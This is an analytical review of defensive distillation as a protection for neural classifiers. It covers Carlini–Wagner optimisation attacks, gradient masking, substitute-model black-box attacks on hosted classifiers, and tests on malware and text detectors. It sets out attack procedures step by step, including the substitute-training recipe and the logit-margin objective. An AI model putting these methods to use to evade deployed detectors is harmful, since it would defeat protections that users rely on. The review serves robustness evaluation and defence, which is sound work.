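An attacker can avoid the softmax by taking slopes from the logits, as the first published version of the saliency-map attack did. But Carlini and Wagner report that this version also fails on distilled networks, for a reason unrelated to rounding.

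The attack accepts a pair of pixels only if changing them raises the target class's logit and lowers the sum of all the other logits. Every other class counts equally in that sum, however unlikely it is. Suppose a change would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, from −100 to −85. The change would help the attacker, because the least likely class would still have practically no probability. But if the other logits barely move, the sum rises and the attack rejects the pair. Carlini and Wagner find it surprising that the attack works even on ordinary networks.

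Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits T times larger. But larger logits alone can't explain this. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies α and β, the attack's two numbers for each pair of pixels, by 100. This changes neither their signs nor the ranking of the pairs, so the attack would change the same pixels in the same order. Distillation must also alter the slopes of the logits relative to one another, perhaps by making the scores of very unlikely classes vary more. That would fit Carlini and Wagner's account of the flaw, but they don't measure this effect.

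### The first successful attack

Carlini and Wagner's first break, in July 2016, was a modified saliency-map attack. Carlini and Wagner went back to the softmax probabilities but divided the logits by T first, so that the attack used

F̂(x) = softmax(z(x)/T)

They also replaced the product −α·β with the difference α − β, and searched for one pixel at a time instead of a pair, which made each round several hundred times cheaper. For a target class t, the attack changes the pixel p with the largest value of

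2 ∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xₚ

The probabilities sum to one, so the second term is always zero and the attack just changes whichever pixel raises the target's probability fastest. The 2015 version already did this with pairs of pixels. Almost all of the improvement must therefore come from dividing by T.

On MNIST, against a network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The original attack had succeeded less than 1% of the time with the same limit of 112 pixels. Carlini and Wagner checked that the modified attack also worked at other temperatures between 1 and 100.

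Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. These figures suggest that the distilled network is easier to fool, but Carlini and Wagner warn that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. The original attack did better against an ordinary network in 2015, so the modified one may be weaker on such networks. The experiment is good evidence that distilled networks can be fooled by changing at most 112 pixels. It is weak evidence about which network is more robust, because a greedy search can change more pixels than necessary, and the excess can differ between networks.

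### An objective that does not saturate

Their second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the greedy search with an optimisation. To turn an image x into one that the network classifies as t, Carlini and Wagner look for the change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), 0 )

The first term, the squared L2 distance, keeps the change small. The function f measures how far the target's logit is behind its strongest rival. If the logits for classes A, B and C are 9, 5 and 1, and C is the target, f is 8. It falls to zero when C draws level, and from then on the attack has no reason to do anything but shrink the change. (A more general version keeps pushing until the target leads by a chosen margin, which matters for transfer attacks.)

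The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image. If it is too large, the attack moves the image quickly towards the target class, however far that takes it from the original. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that produces a misclassification usually works best. They find it by binary search, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value tried.

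Every pixel must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping the pixels to this range can leave the optimiser stuck at the edge. The attack therefore writes each pixel of the new image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w instead. Afterwards it rounds the pixels to the 256 brightness levels of a real image and checks that the result still fools the network.

A difference of logits has no flat region like the one the softmax creates. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes f and its gradient 100 times larger, but a c that is 100 times smaller cancels this exactly and leaves the solution unchanged. The search for c makes this adjustment automatically. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change f, because f depends only on differences between logits.

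Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f on ordinary networks, including the logit difference above and the same difference computed from softmax probabilities. Comparing these two tests the effect of saturation. On MNIST, with randomly chosen target classes, the logit version succeeded every time and the probability version 44% of the time. For the hardest target class of each image, the rates were 100% and 18%. A saturated softmax can therefore make an attack much less successful even on a network with no defence. For another objective based on the target's probability, the attack needed an average c of about a million to get started, and a constant that large leaves distance with little influence once the attack is out of the flat region.

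The attacks for the other two measures build on the L2 attack. To change few pixels (L0), the attacker runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, fixes that pixel at its original value and repeats the process until the attack finds no solution. To keep the largest single change small (L∞), the attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold step by step. Penalising only the largest change does not work well, because the optimiser keeps reducing the change to one pixel while the change to another grows.

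On undefended MNIST networks, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average for a random target, compared with 45 for Papernot and colleagues' saliency-map attack on probabilities. Their attack therefore changed nearly three times as many pixels as necessary, although they had assumed in 2015 that existing attacks were approximately optimal. The true minimum may be lower still, since the L0 attack also gives only an upper bound on it.

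Carlini and Wagner then distilled networks at T = 100 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, following the original recipe. Every earlier attack failed on them, but the three new attacks reached their targets on 100% of images. The success rate alone is limited evidence against distillation, because the attacks could change an image by any amount and a large enough change can fool almost any classifier. The case against distillation therefore depends on how much the attacks had to change the images.

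### How far away were the adversarial examples?

The table gives Carlini and Wagner's average distances for randomly chosen target classes.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary network | Distilled at T = 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 (pixels) | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
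| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value", with the L0 and L2 attacks performing slightly worse than before and the L∞ attack about the same. This fairly describes the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 two of the three distances rose by more than three quarters. The L2 distance also rose for the easiest target class of each image, from 0.17 to 0.36, and for the hardest, from 0.51 to 0.92.

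Even after the increase on CIFAR-10, a person would be unlikely to notice the change to an image. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, an L2 distance of 0.33 is a change of about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255, and 0.60 is a change of about 2.8. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner needed to change 19 pixels for a random target and 10 for the easiest one, far fewer than the average of about 108 that Papernot and colleagues had reported.

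#### The effect of temperature

Raising the distillation temperature made one attack fail more often, but it did not make networks more robust by moving adversarial examples farther from the original inputs. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked them with both the saliency-map attack and their new attack. The saliency-map attack's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as it had in 2015. The average L2 distance of the adversarial examples found by the new attack did not change with temperature (the correlation was −0.05).

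This result doesn't completely rule out a gain from distillation. The experiment compared distilled networks with one another, so the correlation would not show any benefit they all shared. It also used only MNIST, where the gain was already small.

#### Was the small gain real?

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern when they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on their own distilled networks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. With distillation, the average L2 distance for random targets rose from 2.005 to 2.240 on MNIST (12%) and from 0.372 to 0.624 on CIFAR-10 (68%). For untargeted attacks, the increases were 3% and 46%. This makes it less likely that the pattern is due to a chance difference between two trained networks, at least for CIFAR-10.

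But all of these distances are upper bounds. The scaling argument shows that the ideal solution to the attack's optimisation problem doesn't depend on the size of the logits. A real optimiser with a fixed number of steps could still do a little worse when the logits are a hundred times larger, and the larger distances it found would look like robustness. Ruling this out requires a measurement that doesn't depend on an attack.

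Weng and colleagues proposed a robustness score called CLEVER. It divides the predicted class's lead over another class by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink near the image. With a lead of 4 and a maximum rate of 8, no change smaller than 0.5 can close the gap. Nobody can check the rate at every nearby point, so CLEVER samples points at random and estimates the maximum statistically. After distillation, the L2 score for random targets rose from 1.227 to 1.340 on MNIST and from 0.146 to 0.307 on CIFAR-10. Weng and colleagues concluded that distillation had made the networks more resilient.

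Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER only estimates a lower bound, and that the estimate can be too high. If a network's output is flat almost everywhere, the gradient will be close to zero at nearly every randomly sampled point, and CLEVER will rate the network as very robust. He gave the example of a network that first rounds its inputs to fixed steps, and added that saturated units could have the same effect through rounding. The objection is serious for CLEVER in general and an obvious concern for distilled networks, but it probably doesn't explain these particular scores. Weng and colleagues capped the score at 5, and a vanishing gradient would have pushed the distilled networks up to that cap, but their average scores were far below it.

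A proof would be better than an estimate. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, calculate the range of values that each neuron can take when every pixel may change by up to ε, working through the network layer by layer. They then find the largest ε at which the predicted class's logit is certain to stay ahead. Since this calculation never uses the softmax, saturation can't inflate it. These are their guaranteed L∞ distances on MNIST for random targets:

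| Network | Ordinary | Distilled at T = 100 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.173 |
| Four layers | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.112 |

The guaranteed distance rose by about 70% in the first network and more than doubled in the second. Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, raised it far more. But a higher guarantee doesn't prove a higher minimum distance. Attacks on an ordinary three-layer network of this size found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.148, so its true average minimum could be as low as its guarantee of 0.022 or as high as 0.148. The distilled network's guarantee of 0.038 falls inside that range, so distillation might only have made the network easier to analyse.

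A small real gain in robustness seems more likely than none, especially on CIFAR-10. The distances found by two groups' attacks, the CLEVER estimates and the guaranteed distances all rose, and these methods have different weaknesses. The size of the gain is uncertain. For random targets and untargeted attacks, the two groups' L2 distances rose by between 3% and 25% on MNIST and between 46% and 82% on CIFAR-10, and for some other choices of target class the CIFAR-10 distance more than doubled. The gain is of little use to a defender, because an attacker who knows about the defence can still alter the network's answer on every image, usually with changes too small for a person to notice.

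### The puzzle of the fast gradient sign method

Vanishing gradients would explain why the one-step fast gradient sign method had almost always failed against a network distilled at T = 100. But Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation remained effective against this method even when the attacker divided the logits by T, and added, "We are unable to explain this phenomenon." They cite the 2016 report by Papernot and McDaniel, which gives the success rates but doesn't describe dividing the logits, so it is unclear which experiment the remark refers to.

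Later work explains why the unmodified attack failed against distilled networks. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) had suggested that distillation reduces gradients near the training points. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, distilled networks at T = 50 on MNIST and two other sets of character images, then examined the attacked images. On MNIST and one of the other sets, the untargeted attack usually returned the original image unchanged because the gradient had rounded to zero. When they switched to the targeted version of the same attack, the gradients were no longer zero, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as the other networks.

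Katzir and Elovici worked out why the targeted version behaves differently. Both versions use the cross-entropy loss, −log Pᵧ, where y is the true class in an untargeted attack and the target class in a targeted one. The slope of this loss with respect to the logit zᵢ is Pᵢ − 1 if i is the class y, and Pᵢ otherwise. In a saturated network the true class has a probability of almost 1 and every other class almost 0. The slopes are then:

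| Logit | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| True class | about 0 | about 1 |
| Target class | about 0 | about −1 |
| Any other class | about 0 | about 0 |

An untargeted attacker tries to increase a loss that is almost flat at zero, while a targeted attacker tries to reduce one that is steep because it uses the logarithm of the target class's probability, P. The slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P, which can be of ordinary size even when both are tiny. The saliency-map attack is also targeted, but it uses the probabilities without the logarithm, so its slopes stay tiny. The targeted loss can also fail if the software computes P and rounds it to zero before taking the logarithm.

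Katzir and Elovici were led to this analysis by an experiment in which they trained a network to tell apart two randomly chosen MNIST digits and distilled it at T = 30. The untargeted attack mostly failed and the targeted one succeeded, so they concluded that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks and unsuitable against targeted ones. But with two classes there is only one wrong answer, so both attacks have the same goal. Their gradients also lie along the same line, since the untargeted gradient is a tiny multiple of the slope of the logit gap and the targeted gradient is a multiple of about 1. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient, so the two attacks would take the same step if the computer did not round. The protection against untargeted attacks is therefore a side effect of limited numerical precision. An attacker who will accept any wrong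 class can also get around it by trying each class as a target.

Katzir and Elovici also drew a broader conclusion, that nobody can block targeted attacks without making the network unable to learn, because these attacks use the same kind of gradient that trains it. This doesn't follow, because a network can have a usable gradient and still be fooled only by a large change to its input. The adversarially trained three-layer network in the certification tests had a guaranteed distance nearly eight times that of the ordinary network, and its accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 97.3%.

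None of this explains why the untargeted single-step attack still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, a result that puzzled them. The division should make the gradient usable again, and with two classes it would certainly restore the correct step. One possibility is that a single large step is a poor search. On ordinary MNIST networks, Carlini and Wagner's targeted version of the attack reached a random target class on only 42% of images and never reached the hardest one. Many small steps work much better. When Weng and colleagues used the iterative version on distilled networks, 50 steps were not enough, but 250 steps on CIFAR-10 and 500 on MNIST succeeded 100% of the time. For random targets on MNIST, the average L∞ distance was 0.238 for the distilled network and 0.264 for the ordinary one, so by this measure distillation had not helped.

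## Does defensive distillation stop attackers who never use its gradients, and can it be repaired?

An attacker who cannot get useful gradients from a distilled network can use another network's gradients to make adversarial examples, then try them on the distilled one. Suppose a distilled network's logits are exactly 100 times those of an ordinary network. The two networks then give every image the same class, so any image that fools the ordinary one also fools the distilled one, however small the distilled network's softmax gradients are. Real distilled networks' logits aren't exact multiples of ordinary ones, so some adversarial examples fail to transfer, and the attacker compensates by changing the image more.

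### Adversarial examples with a margin

An attack that stops at the decision boundary produces images that only just fool the network it was run on. A slight difference between two networks' boundaries can then undo it. Carlini and Wagner therefore gave their attack a confidence parameter, κ, which changes the objective to

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

With κ = 0, this is the objective described earlier. With κ = 20, the attack continues until the target class's logit is 20 above the next-highest logit, which in an ordinary softmax means odds of about 500 million to one in favour of the target over that class.

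They first tried this on two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose roughly linearly with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. When they replaced the second network with one distilled at T = 100, the share still reached 100%, but only at κ = 40.

Carlini and Wagner remark on this difference without explaining it. Logit inflation can't be the reason, because κ is a margin in the ordinary network's logits. The experiment can't distinguish between two other explanations. The distilled network's boundary may lie slightly further from the images, which would fit the small gain measured under direct attacks, or it may run through different places, so that examples made on an ordinary network are less likely to fool the distilled one.

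Doubling κ also need not double the change to the image. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example. If the target's lead over the other classes rises the same way, κ = 40 requires less than twice the change of κ = 20, because both attacks must first overcome the original class's lead. They give no distances for the transferred examples, so it is unclear how visible the changes were.

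### Copying the network through its answers

That test gave the attacker real training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, described an attack that needs only a handful of images and the labels that the target network returns. The group included several of the defence's inventors. The attacker trains a copy, called a substitute, as follows:

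1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Ask the target network for the label of every input in the set.
3. Train the substitute on these labels.
4. For each input x, add a new one, x + λ · sign(s), where s holds the slopes of the substitute's output for the label that the target gave, and λ is 0.1.
5. Return to step 2 with the enlarged set. After about six rounds, run an ordinary gradient attack on the substitute and send the results to the target.

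Step 4 doubles the set each round by adding inputs where the substitute's output changes fastest. Substitutes trained on random-noise queries failed to learn.

An attacker's copy of a classifier doesn't have to be accurate to produce adversarial examples that fool the original. Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that the online service MetaMind had trained for them without revealing its design. They trained one substitute starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop's trackpad, and it reached an accuracy of only 67%. Even so, 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on it with the fast gradient sign method fooled MetaMind's classifier when every pixel could change by ε = 0.3. With a substitute that started from 150 MNIST test images, the rate was 84.24%. Similar attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96.19% and 88.94% of the time after 800 queries.

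None of these services used defensive distillation, so the group trained its own distilled digit networks at T = 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they ran it directly on the distilled networks, but succeeded at every temperature when they ran it on a substitute, which is not distilled and so still has usable gradients.

This attacker does need larger changes because it doesn't use the target's gradients. A change of 0.3 per pixel is easy to see on a digit, whereas Carlini and Wagner's direct attack on a distilled MNIST network needed an average of 0.18, even when it had to reach a randomly chosen class.

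#### When the weaker attacker does better

An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who sees only its labels. If the label-only attacker does better, the network's gradients are misleading, so comparing the two is a useful check for gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues also made this comparison on digit networks they had trained on adversarial examples. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

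| ε in training | ε in the attack | Direct attack | Attack through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The network trained on small changes shows the same symptom as a distilled one. Training on larger changes nearly removes it, and at ε = 0.4 the direct attack is the stronger of the two, as it should be. All four rows come from a single-step attack, so they are little guide to how these networks would fare against a stronger attack. They suggest that masking is avoidable, and Papernot and colleagues concluded that defending against larger changes was the more promising direction.

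### The 2017 revision

Papernot and McDaniel revised the defence in 2017 to try to fix its two known failures, against transfer attacks and optimisation attacks. They kept the two rounds of training but changed the labels that the first network passes to the second.

The first network trains normally, at T = 1. The defender then runs it on each training image about 20 times with dropout switched on, which disables a random selection of neurons on each run. If the logits vary a lot between runs, the network is unsure about the image. The uncertainty σ(x) is the average over the runs of the squared distance between the logits and their mean. The second network has one extra class, for outliers, and its labels are:

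- correct class: 1 − α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ
- outlier class: α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ
- every other class: 0

Here σₘₐₓ is the largest uncertainty in the data, and α was 0.9. A digit with a third of the maximum uncertainty gets 0.7 for its correct class and 0.3 for the outlier class. Above about 56% of the maximum, the outlier class gets the larger share, so the second network learns to classify such digits as outliers. This training was meant to make it do the same with adversarial examples, which lie away from the training data.

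Little of the original method remains. Its inventors credited its success to the relative probabilities of the wrong classes, which are now all zero. In later tests, the apparent protection turned out to come from the high temperature, which is also gone because both networks stay at T = 1.

The training loss also has a new term, intended to help against very small changes, and its printed formula can't do that:

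−γ · max( largest wrong logit − correct logit, κ ), with κ = 40

The largest wrong logit excludes the outlier class. The correct class is normally ahead, so the difference is negative, the maximum is 40 and the term is constant. Papernot and McDaniel presumably meant −κ and a plus sign, which would reward the correct class for leading by up to 40. If training produced a lead that large, the softmax's slopes towards the other digits would again be tiny, around 10⁻¹⁸, but the term's small weight (γ = 0.0005) may have kept the lead well below 40.

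#### How well did it do?

Papernot and McDaniel tested the revision only on MNIST. The revised network's accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and it assigned fewer than 1% of ordinary digits to the outlier class. They attacked it with the fast gradient method, the saliency-map attack and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, which succeeded against the undefended network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time respectively. They counted an attack on the revised network as a failure if the network recovered the original digit or chose the outlier class.

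The network handled a large fraction of the images from the first two attacks as long as the L2 distance was below 4. A distance of 4 is a substantial change, since digits began to look visibly different at about 5. However, an "evasion window" remained against the optimisation attack at confidence settings between 2 and 2.5. This is a serious weakness because an attacker can choose the setting and needs only one that works.

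The attacks had full access to the revised network, but not all of them were adaptive. The saliency-map and optimisation attacks aimed at a randomly chosen real digit, never at the outlier class. Papernot and McDaniel mention no target for the fast gradient method. Without a target, the method raises the alternatives that already have the most probability, and on this network the most probable alternative will often be the outlier class. The attack may therefore have pushed images into the outlier class, as the defender intended. An attacker who knew about that class would aim at a real digit and hold the outlier logit down.

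Their transfer tests are more encouraging. They made adversarial examples on other networks with the same architecture and training data, some defended and some not. These examples fooled the revised network about as often as direct attacks did. By the check above, this is evidence against severe gradient masking, at least if the direct attacks were reasonably strong. They called the evaluation preliminary.

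They also wrote that the defence's most appealing feature was that the defender never has to generate adversarial examples, and suggested combining the defence with adversarial training in future. The versions of distillation that withstand strong attacks require the defender to generate these examples.

### Distillation with attacked images

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, trained a student network to match its teacher even when someone is attacking the student. For each training image x with label y, the method attacks the current student to find a harmful change δ within a fixed budget. It then adjusts the student to minimise

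α · T² · KL( G(x + δ), F(x) ) + (1 − α) · loss( G(x), y )

F is the teacher and G is the student. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their probabilities are at temperature T, and the factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. In most experiments α was 1, which removes the second term. The student then learns to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, whereas defensive distillation compares the two networks on clean images only.

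Their CIFAR-10 results show where the robustness comes from. In each row the student is MobileNetV2, a small network meant for phones. The last column gives its accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255.

| Teacher | Student's training images | Student's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 44.61% |
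| Adversarially trained | Clean | 38.21% |
| Adversarially trained | Attacked | 50.22% |
| None | Attacked | 46.90% |

If neither network trains on attacked images, the student has no robustness. When training includes them, even a teacher that is right 0% of the time under attack can have a fairly robust student. A robust teacher adds about 3 points to what adversarial training achieves alone, and the student in the fourth row did better than its teacher, which scored 44.46%. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) likewise describes adversarial training as the real source of robustness and distillation as an efficient way to pass it on.

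#### Why saturation is not involved

The protection that students gain from a robust teacher does not seem to come from inflated logits, because it persisted at T = 1. Goldblum and colleagues varied the temperature for students that learned from a robust teacher on clean images. Accuracy under attack was 35.44% at T = 1, 38.55% at T = 10 and 38.65% at T = 100. Defensive distillation, by contrast, had seemed to work only at high temperatures. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of one student trained on attacked images only slightly, from 50.42% to 49.98%.

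The 0.0% in the first row of the table seems to conflict with the 91.09% accuracy that Xuan and colleagues' network, trained at T = 30, kept under a similar attack. The difference probably comes from how the teachers were trained. Goldblum and colleagues describe theirs as naturally trained, and apparently raised the temperature to 30 only for the distillation. A student can match such a teacher's softened probabilities only by copying its logits, which are of ordinary size, so nothing saturates and the attack's gradients work. Xuan and colleagues trained on hard labels at the high temperature, which does inflate the logits. If so, the result in the table is not quite the test of defensive distillation that Goldblum and colleagues took it to be, but it supports the same diagnosis.

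#### Clean images are not enough

A student distilled on clean images does not reliably inherit its teacher's robustness. When Goldblum and colleagues replaced the teacher with a larger adversarially trained network, accuracy under attack was 45.75% for the teacher but 5.46% for the student trained on clean images. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) concluded that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness, and proposed also training the student to match the teacher's input gradients.

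Some researchers still train students this way. Ullah, Zaidi and Munir (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, use several adversarially trained teachers to train a student on clean images. They confusingly call the method defensive distillation, though it shares little with the 2015 defence of that name, whose teacher was trained only on clean images.

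Training on clean images saves time because attacking every training image is slow. Goldblum and colleagues needed 41 hours to train a student on attacked images and 5 hours on clean ones. A faster version of their method, which uses each gradient calculation for both the attack and the training, also took about 5 hours, but the student's accuracy under attack fell from 50.42% to 37.07%.

### Results under stronger attacks

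Recent papers generally test such students with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. One of these attacks uses no gradients, and another uses a ratio of logit differences that doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by the same factor. Neither saturation nor logit inflation should therefore make all the attacks fail.

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) compared five methods of this kind. With one teacher, the students' average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.59%, and the best method reached 52.73%. With another robust teacher, the average was 40.68%. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method, and across many teachers, the more robust ones tended to produce less robust students.

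They trace this to images that a small network cannot learn to classify robustly. On CIFAR-10, 60 robustly trained networks of the same 18-layer design all misclassified the same 5,217 training images. If the teacher is confident about such an image, its soft label is almost a hard one, and the student can fit it only by memorising irrelevant details, which an attacker can then exploit. If the teacher is unsure, the student does not have to memorise those details. Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified two-layer network, and their experimental results are consistent with the proof. Between its peak and the end of training, robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.23 points with the confident teacher and 0.53 with the unsure one.

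Soft labels thus reduce a kind of overfitting, as the inventors of defensive distillation had hoped, but they do so in networks trained on attacked images, and only if the labels really are soft.

The students remain well behind the best large networks. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) lists teachers with up to 67.73% accuracy under AutoAttack. To narrow the gap, *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) creates separate altered images for the student and the teacher. It reports the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the student methods it compared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

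Some students' robustness can also be proved, and masked gradients cannot affect a proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) combines distillation with training designed to make a network's robustness provable. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, its student was 68.39% accurate under AutoAttack and provably correct on 65.08% of images, so the attacks could have missed adversarial examples for at most about 3% of images. The student's ordinary accuracy was lower than its teacher's, at 79.21% compared with 88.67%. With changes of up to 8/255, this difference grew to almost 20 points.

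## Does defensive distillation do better outside image recognition?

Researchers in applied fields kept recommending and testing defensive distillation long after Carlini and Wagner broke it on images. The review *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* calls it "a powerful tool" for safety in driving, medical diagnosis and financial forecasting. It describes the distilled network as imitating a more complex model, which is true of Hinton and colleagues' compression method but not of the defence.

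A defence that fails on images could still be useful elsewhere. An image attacker can change thousands of pixels by invisible amounts, while a malware author can only add or remove whole features, so even a small real gain might matter more against malware. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) ran the first test on malware in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, training neural networks on the Drebin dataset of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. At Microsoft, Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, used 2.4 million Windows files and recorded what each did in an emulator. Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) tested the defence on news articles and film reviews in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks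 Against Adversarial Examples*. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, attacked software that manages mobile networks, and Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, used images of skin lesions.

| Study | Attack | Adapted to distillation? | Effect of distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
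| Grosse and colleagues | Adds up to 20 app features, chosen by gradient | No | Success falls from 64% to 38.5% at best |
| Stokes and colleagues | Adds or removes file features, chosen by gradient | No | Success falls at T = 10 (graphs only) |
| Soll and colleagues | Changes words, in order of gradient | No | Success stays between 96% and 98% |
| Gajjar and colleagues | Computes changes on a copy of the model | No, but needs no gradients from the model | Attack needs slightly larger changes |
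| Gerhart and Iyangar | Not clear | Not clear | "38% reduction" in success |

### Malware detectors

The attack on Android apps adds one feature at a time. It computes how fast the probability of "benign" would rise with each feature the app lacks, adds the feature with the largest slope, and repeats. It adds only features declared in the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions, because an extra line there doesn't disturb the app's code. If no slope is positive, the attack stops and counts as a failure.

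That stopping rule could make a network look robust when its gradient had only vanished. With only two classes, saturation shrinks every feature's gradient by the same factor, so the best feature stays the best until the computer rounds them all to zero. The attack then stops, even if changing two more features would have been enough. An adapted attack would rank features by their effect on the logit gap, which avoids the problem. Grosse and colleagues published in June 2016, a month before Carlini and Wagner's first break, so it is understandable that they didn't try this.

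It is hard to tell how often the gradient vanished. The paper doesn't give the temperature, and the teachers were detectors already trained with the ordinary softmax, which should have kept the distilled networks' logits at an ordinary size. But some attacks may have stopped early, judging by the number of features they added. On undefended networks where the attack succeeded 35% to 41% of the time, it added 17.5 to 17.8 features on average, which suggests that the average includes failed attempts that ran to the limit of 20. On the distilled networks, where the success rate was also around 40%, the average was only 14 to 16.

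The distilled networks also missed considerably more unaltered malware, and in one setting the false alarm rate rose from 4% to 6.4%, which would mean about 3,000 extra false alarms on Drebin's benign apps. The missed malware makes the defence look better than it is, because the attack's success rate counts only apps that the network detected before the attack. This probably explains only part of the fall in that rate. The distilled network would have to miss about 46 of every 100 unaltered malicious apps before it caught no more attacked malware than the ordinary one. Some of the gain against this particular attack therefore seems real, but the gain is much smaller than the one Papernot and colleagues had reported for digits.

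The Windows study came out 17 months after defensive distillation was broken, but its attacks still used the slopes of the softmax probabilities. Stokes and colleagues tried six attack strategies, some removing features typical of malware and some adding features typical of harmless files. They did not rewrite any real malware, and assumed that an attacker could reimplement the telltale parts. With distillation at T = 10, the attacks succeeded much less often for the same number of feature changes. Stokes and colleagues explained this with the 2015 argument about sensitivity.

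Slopes can round to zero even at this modest temperature. If training inflates the logits tenfold, a gap of 10.4 between logits in an ordinary network becomes 104, which is large enough for the slopes to round to zero. A gap of 10.4 corresponds to odds of about 33,000 to one, which is not unusual confidence for a malware detector. Three of the six strategies chose features at random, but only from those whose slope had the right sign, so they needed the gradient too.

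The results for weight decay, another defence in the same experiments, make saturation a more plausible explanation. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, which tends to keep the logits small, and networks trained this way resisted the attacks less well than networks with no defence. So the networks that looked stronger were probably the ones with larger logits. This is only suggestive, because Stokes and colleagues didn't report logit sizes and weight decay has other effects. Running the attacks again on the logits would have settled whether saturation was the cause.

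### Text

The text attack starts with the word that has the largest gradient. If the word is an adverb, the attack deletes it. Otherwise it replaces the word or inserts another before it, using synonyms, common typing errors and words that occur in only one category. Then it moves to the next word. Inserting "Yukos", the name of a Russian oil company, into a report on Olympic basketball was enough to change its classification from Sports to World.

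Distillation did almost nothing to stop this at any temperature from 10 to 40. The average number of changes needed rose from 3.5 to around 4 for news articles and from 14.8 to between 17 and 19 for film reviews. Most texts needed far fewer, with the median staying at 2 for news and rising from 3 to 4 for reviews. This small benefit did not justify the drop in accuracy on unaltered reviews, from 88.5% to between 78% and 82.5%.

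Soll and colleagues suggest that masking the gradient has little effect because the text attack uses it only to rank words. That can't be the whole explanation, since the saliency-map attack also uses gradients only for ranking, and distillation did stop that attack. A more likely difference is that when the gradient is lost, the saliency-map attack finds no acceptable pair of pixels and stops, whereas the text attack, as Soll and colleagues describe it, can continue with the words in a worse order. Losing the gradient would then make the text attack need more changes rather than fail.

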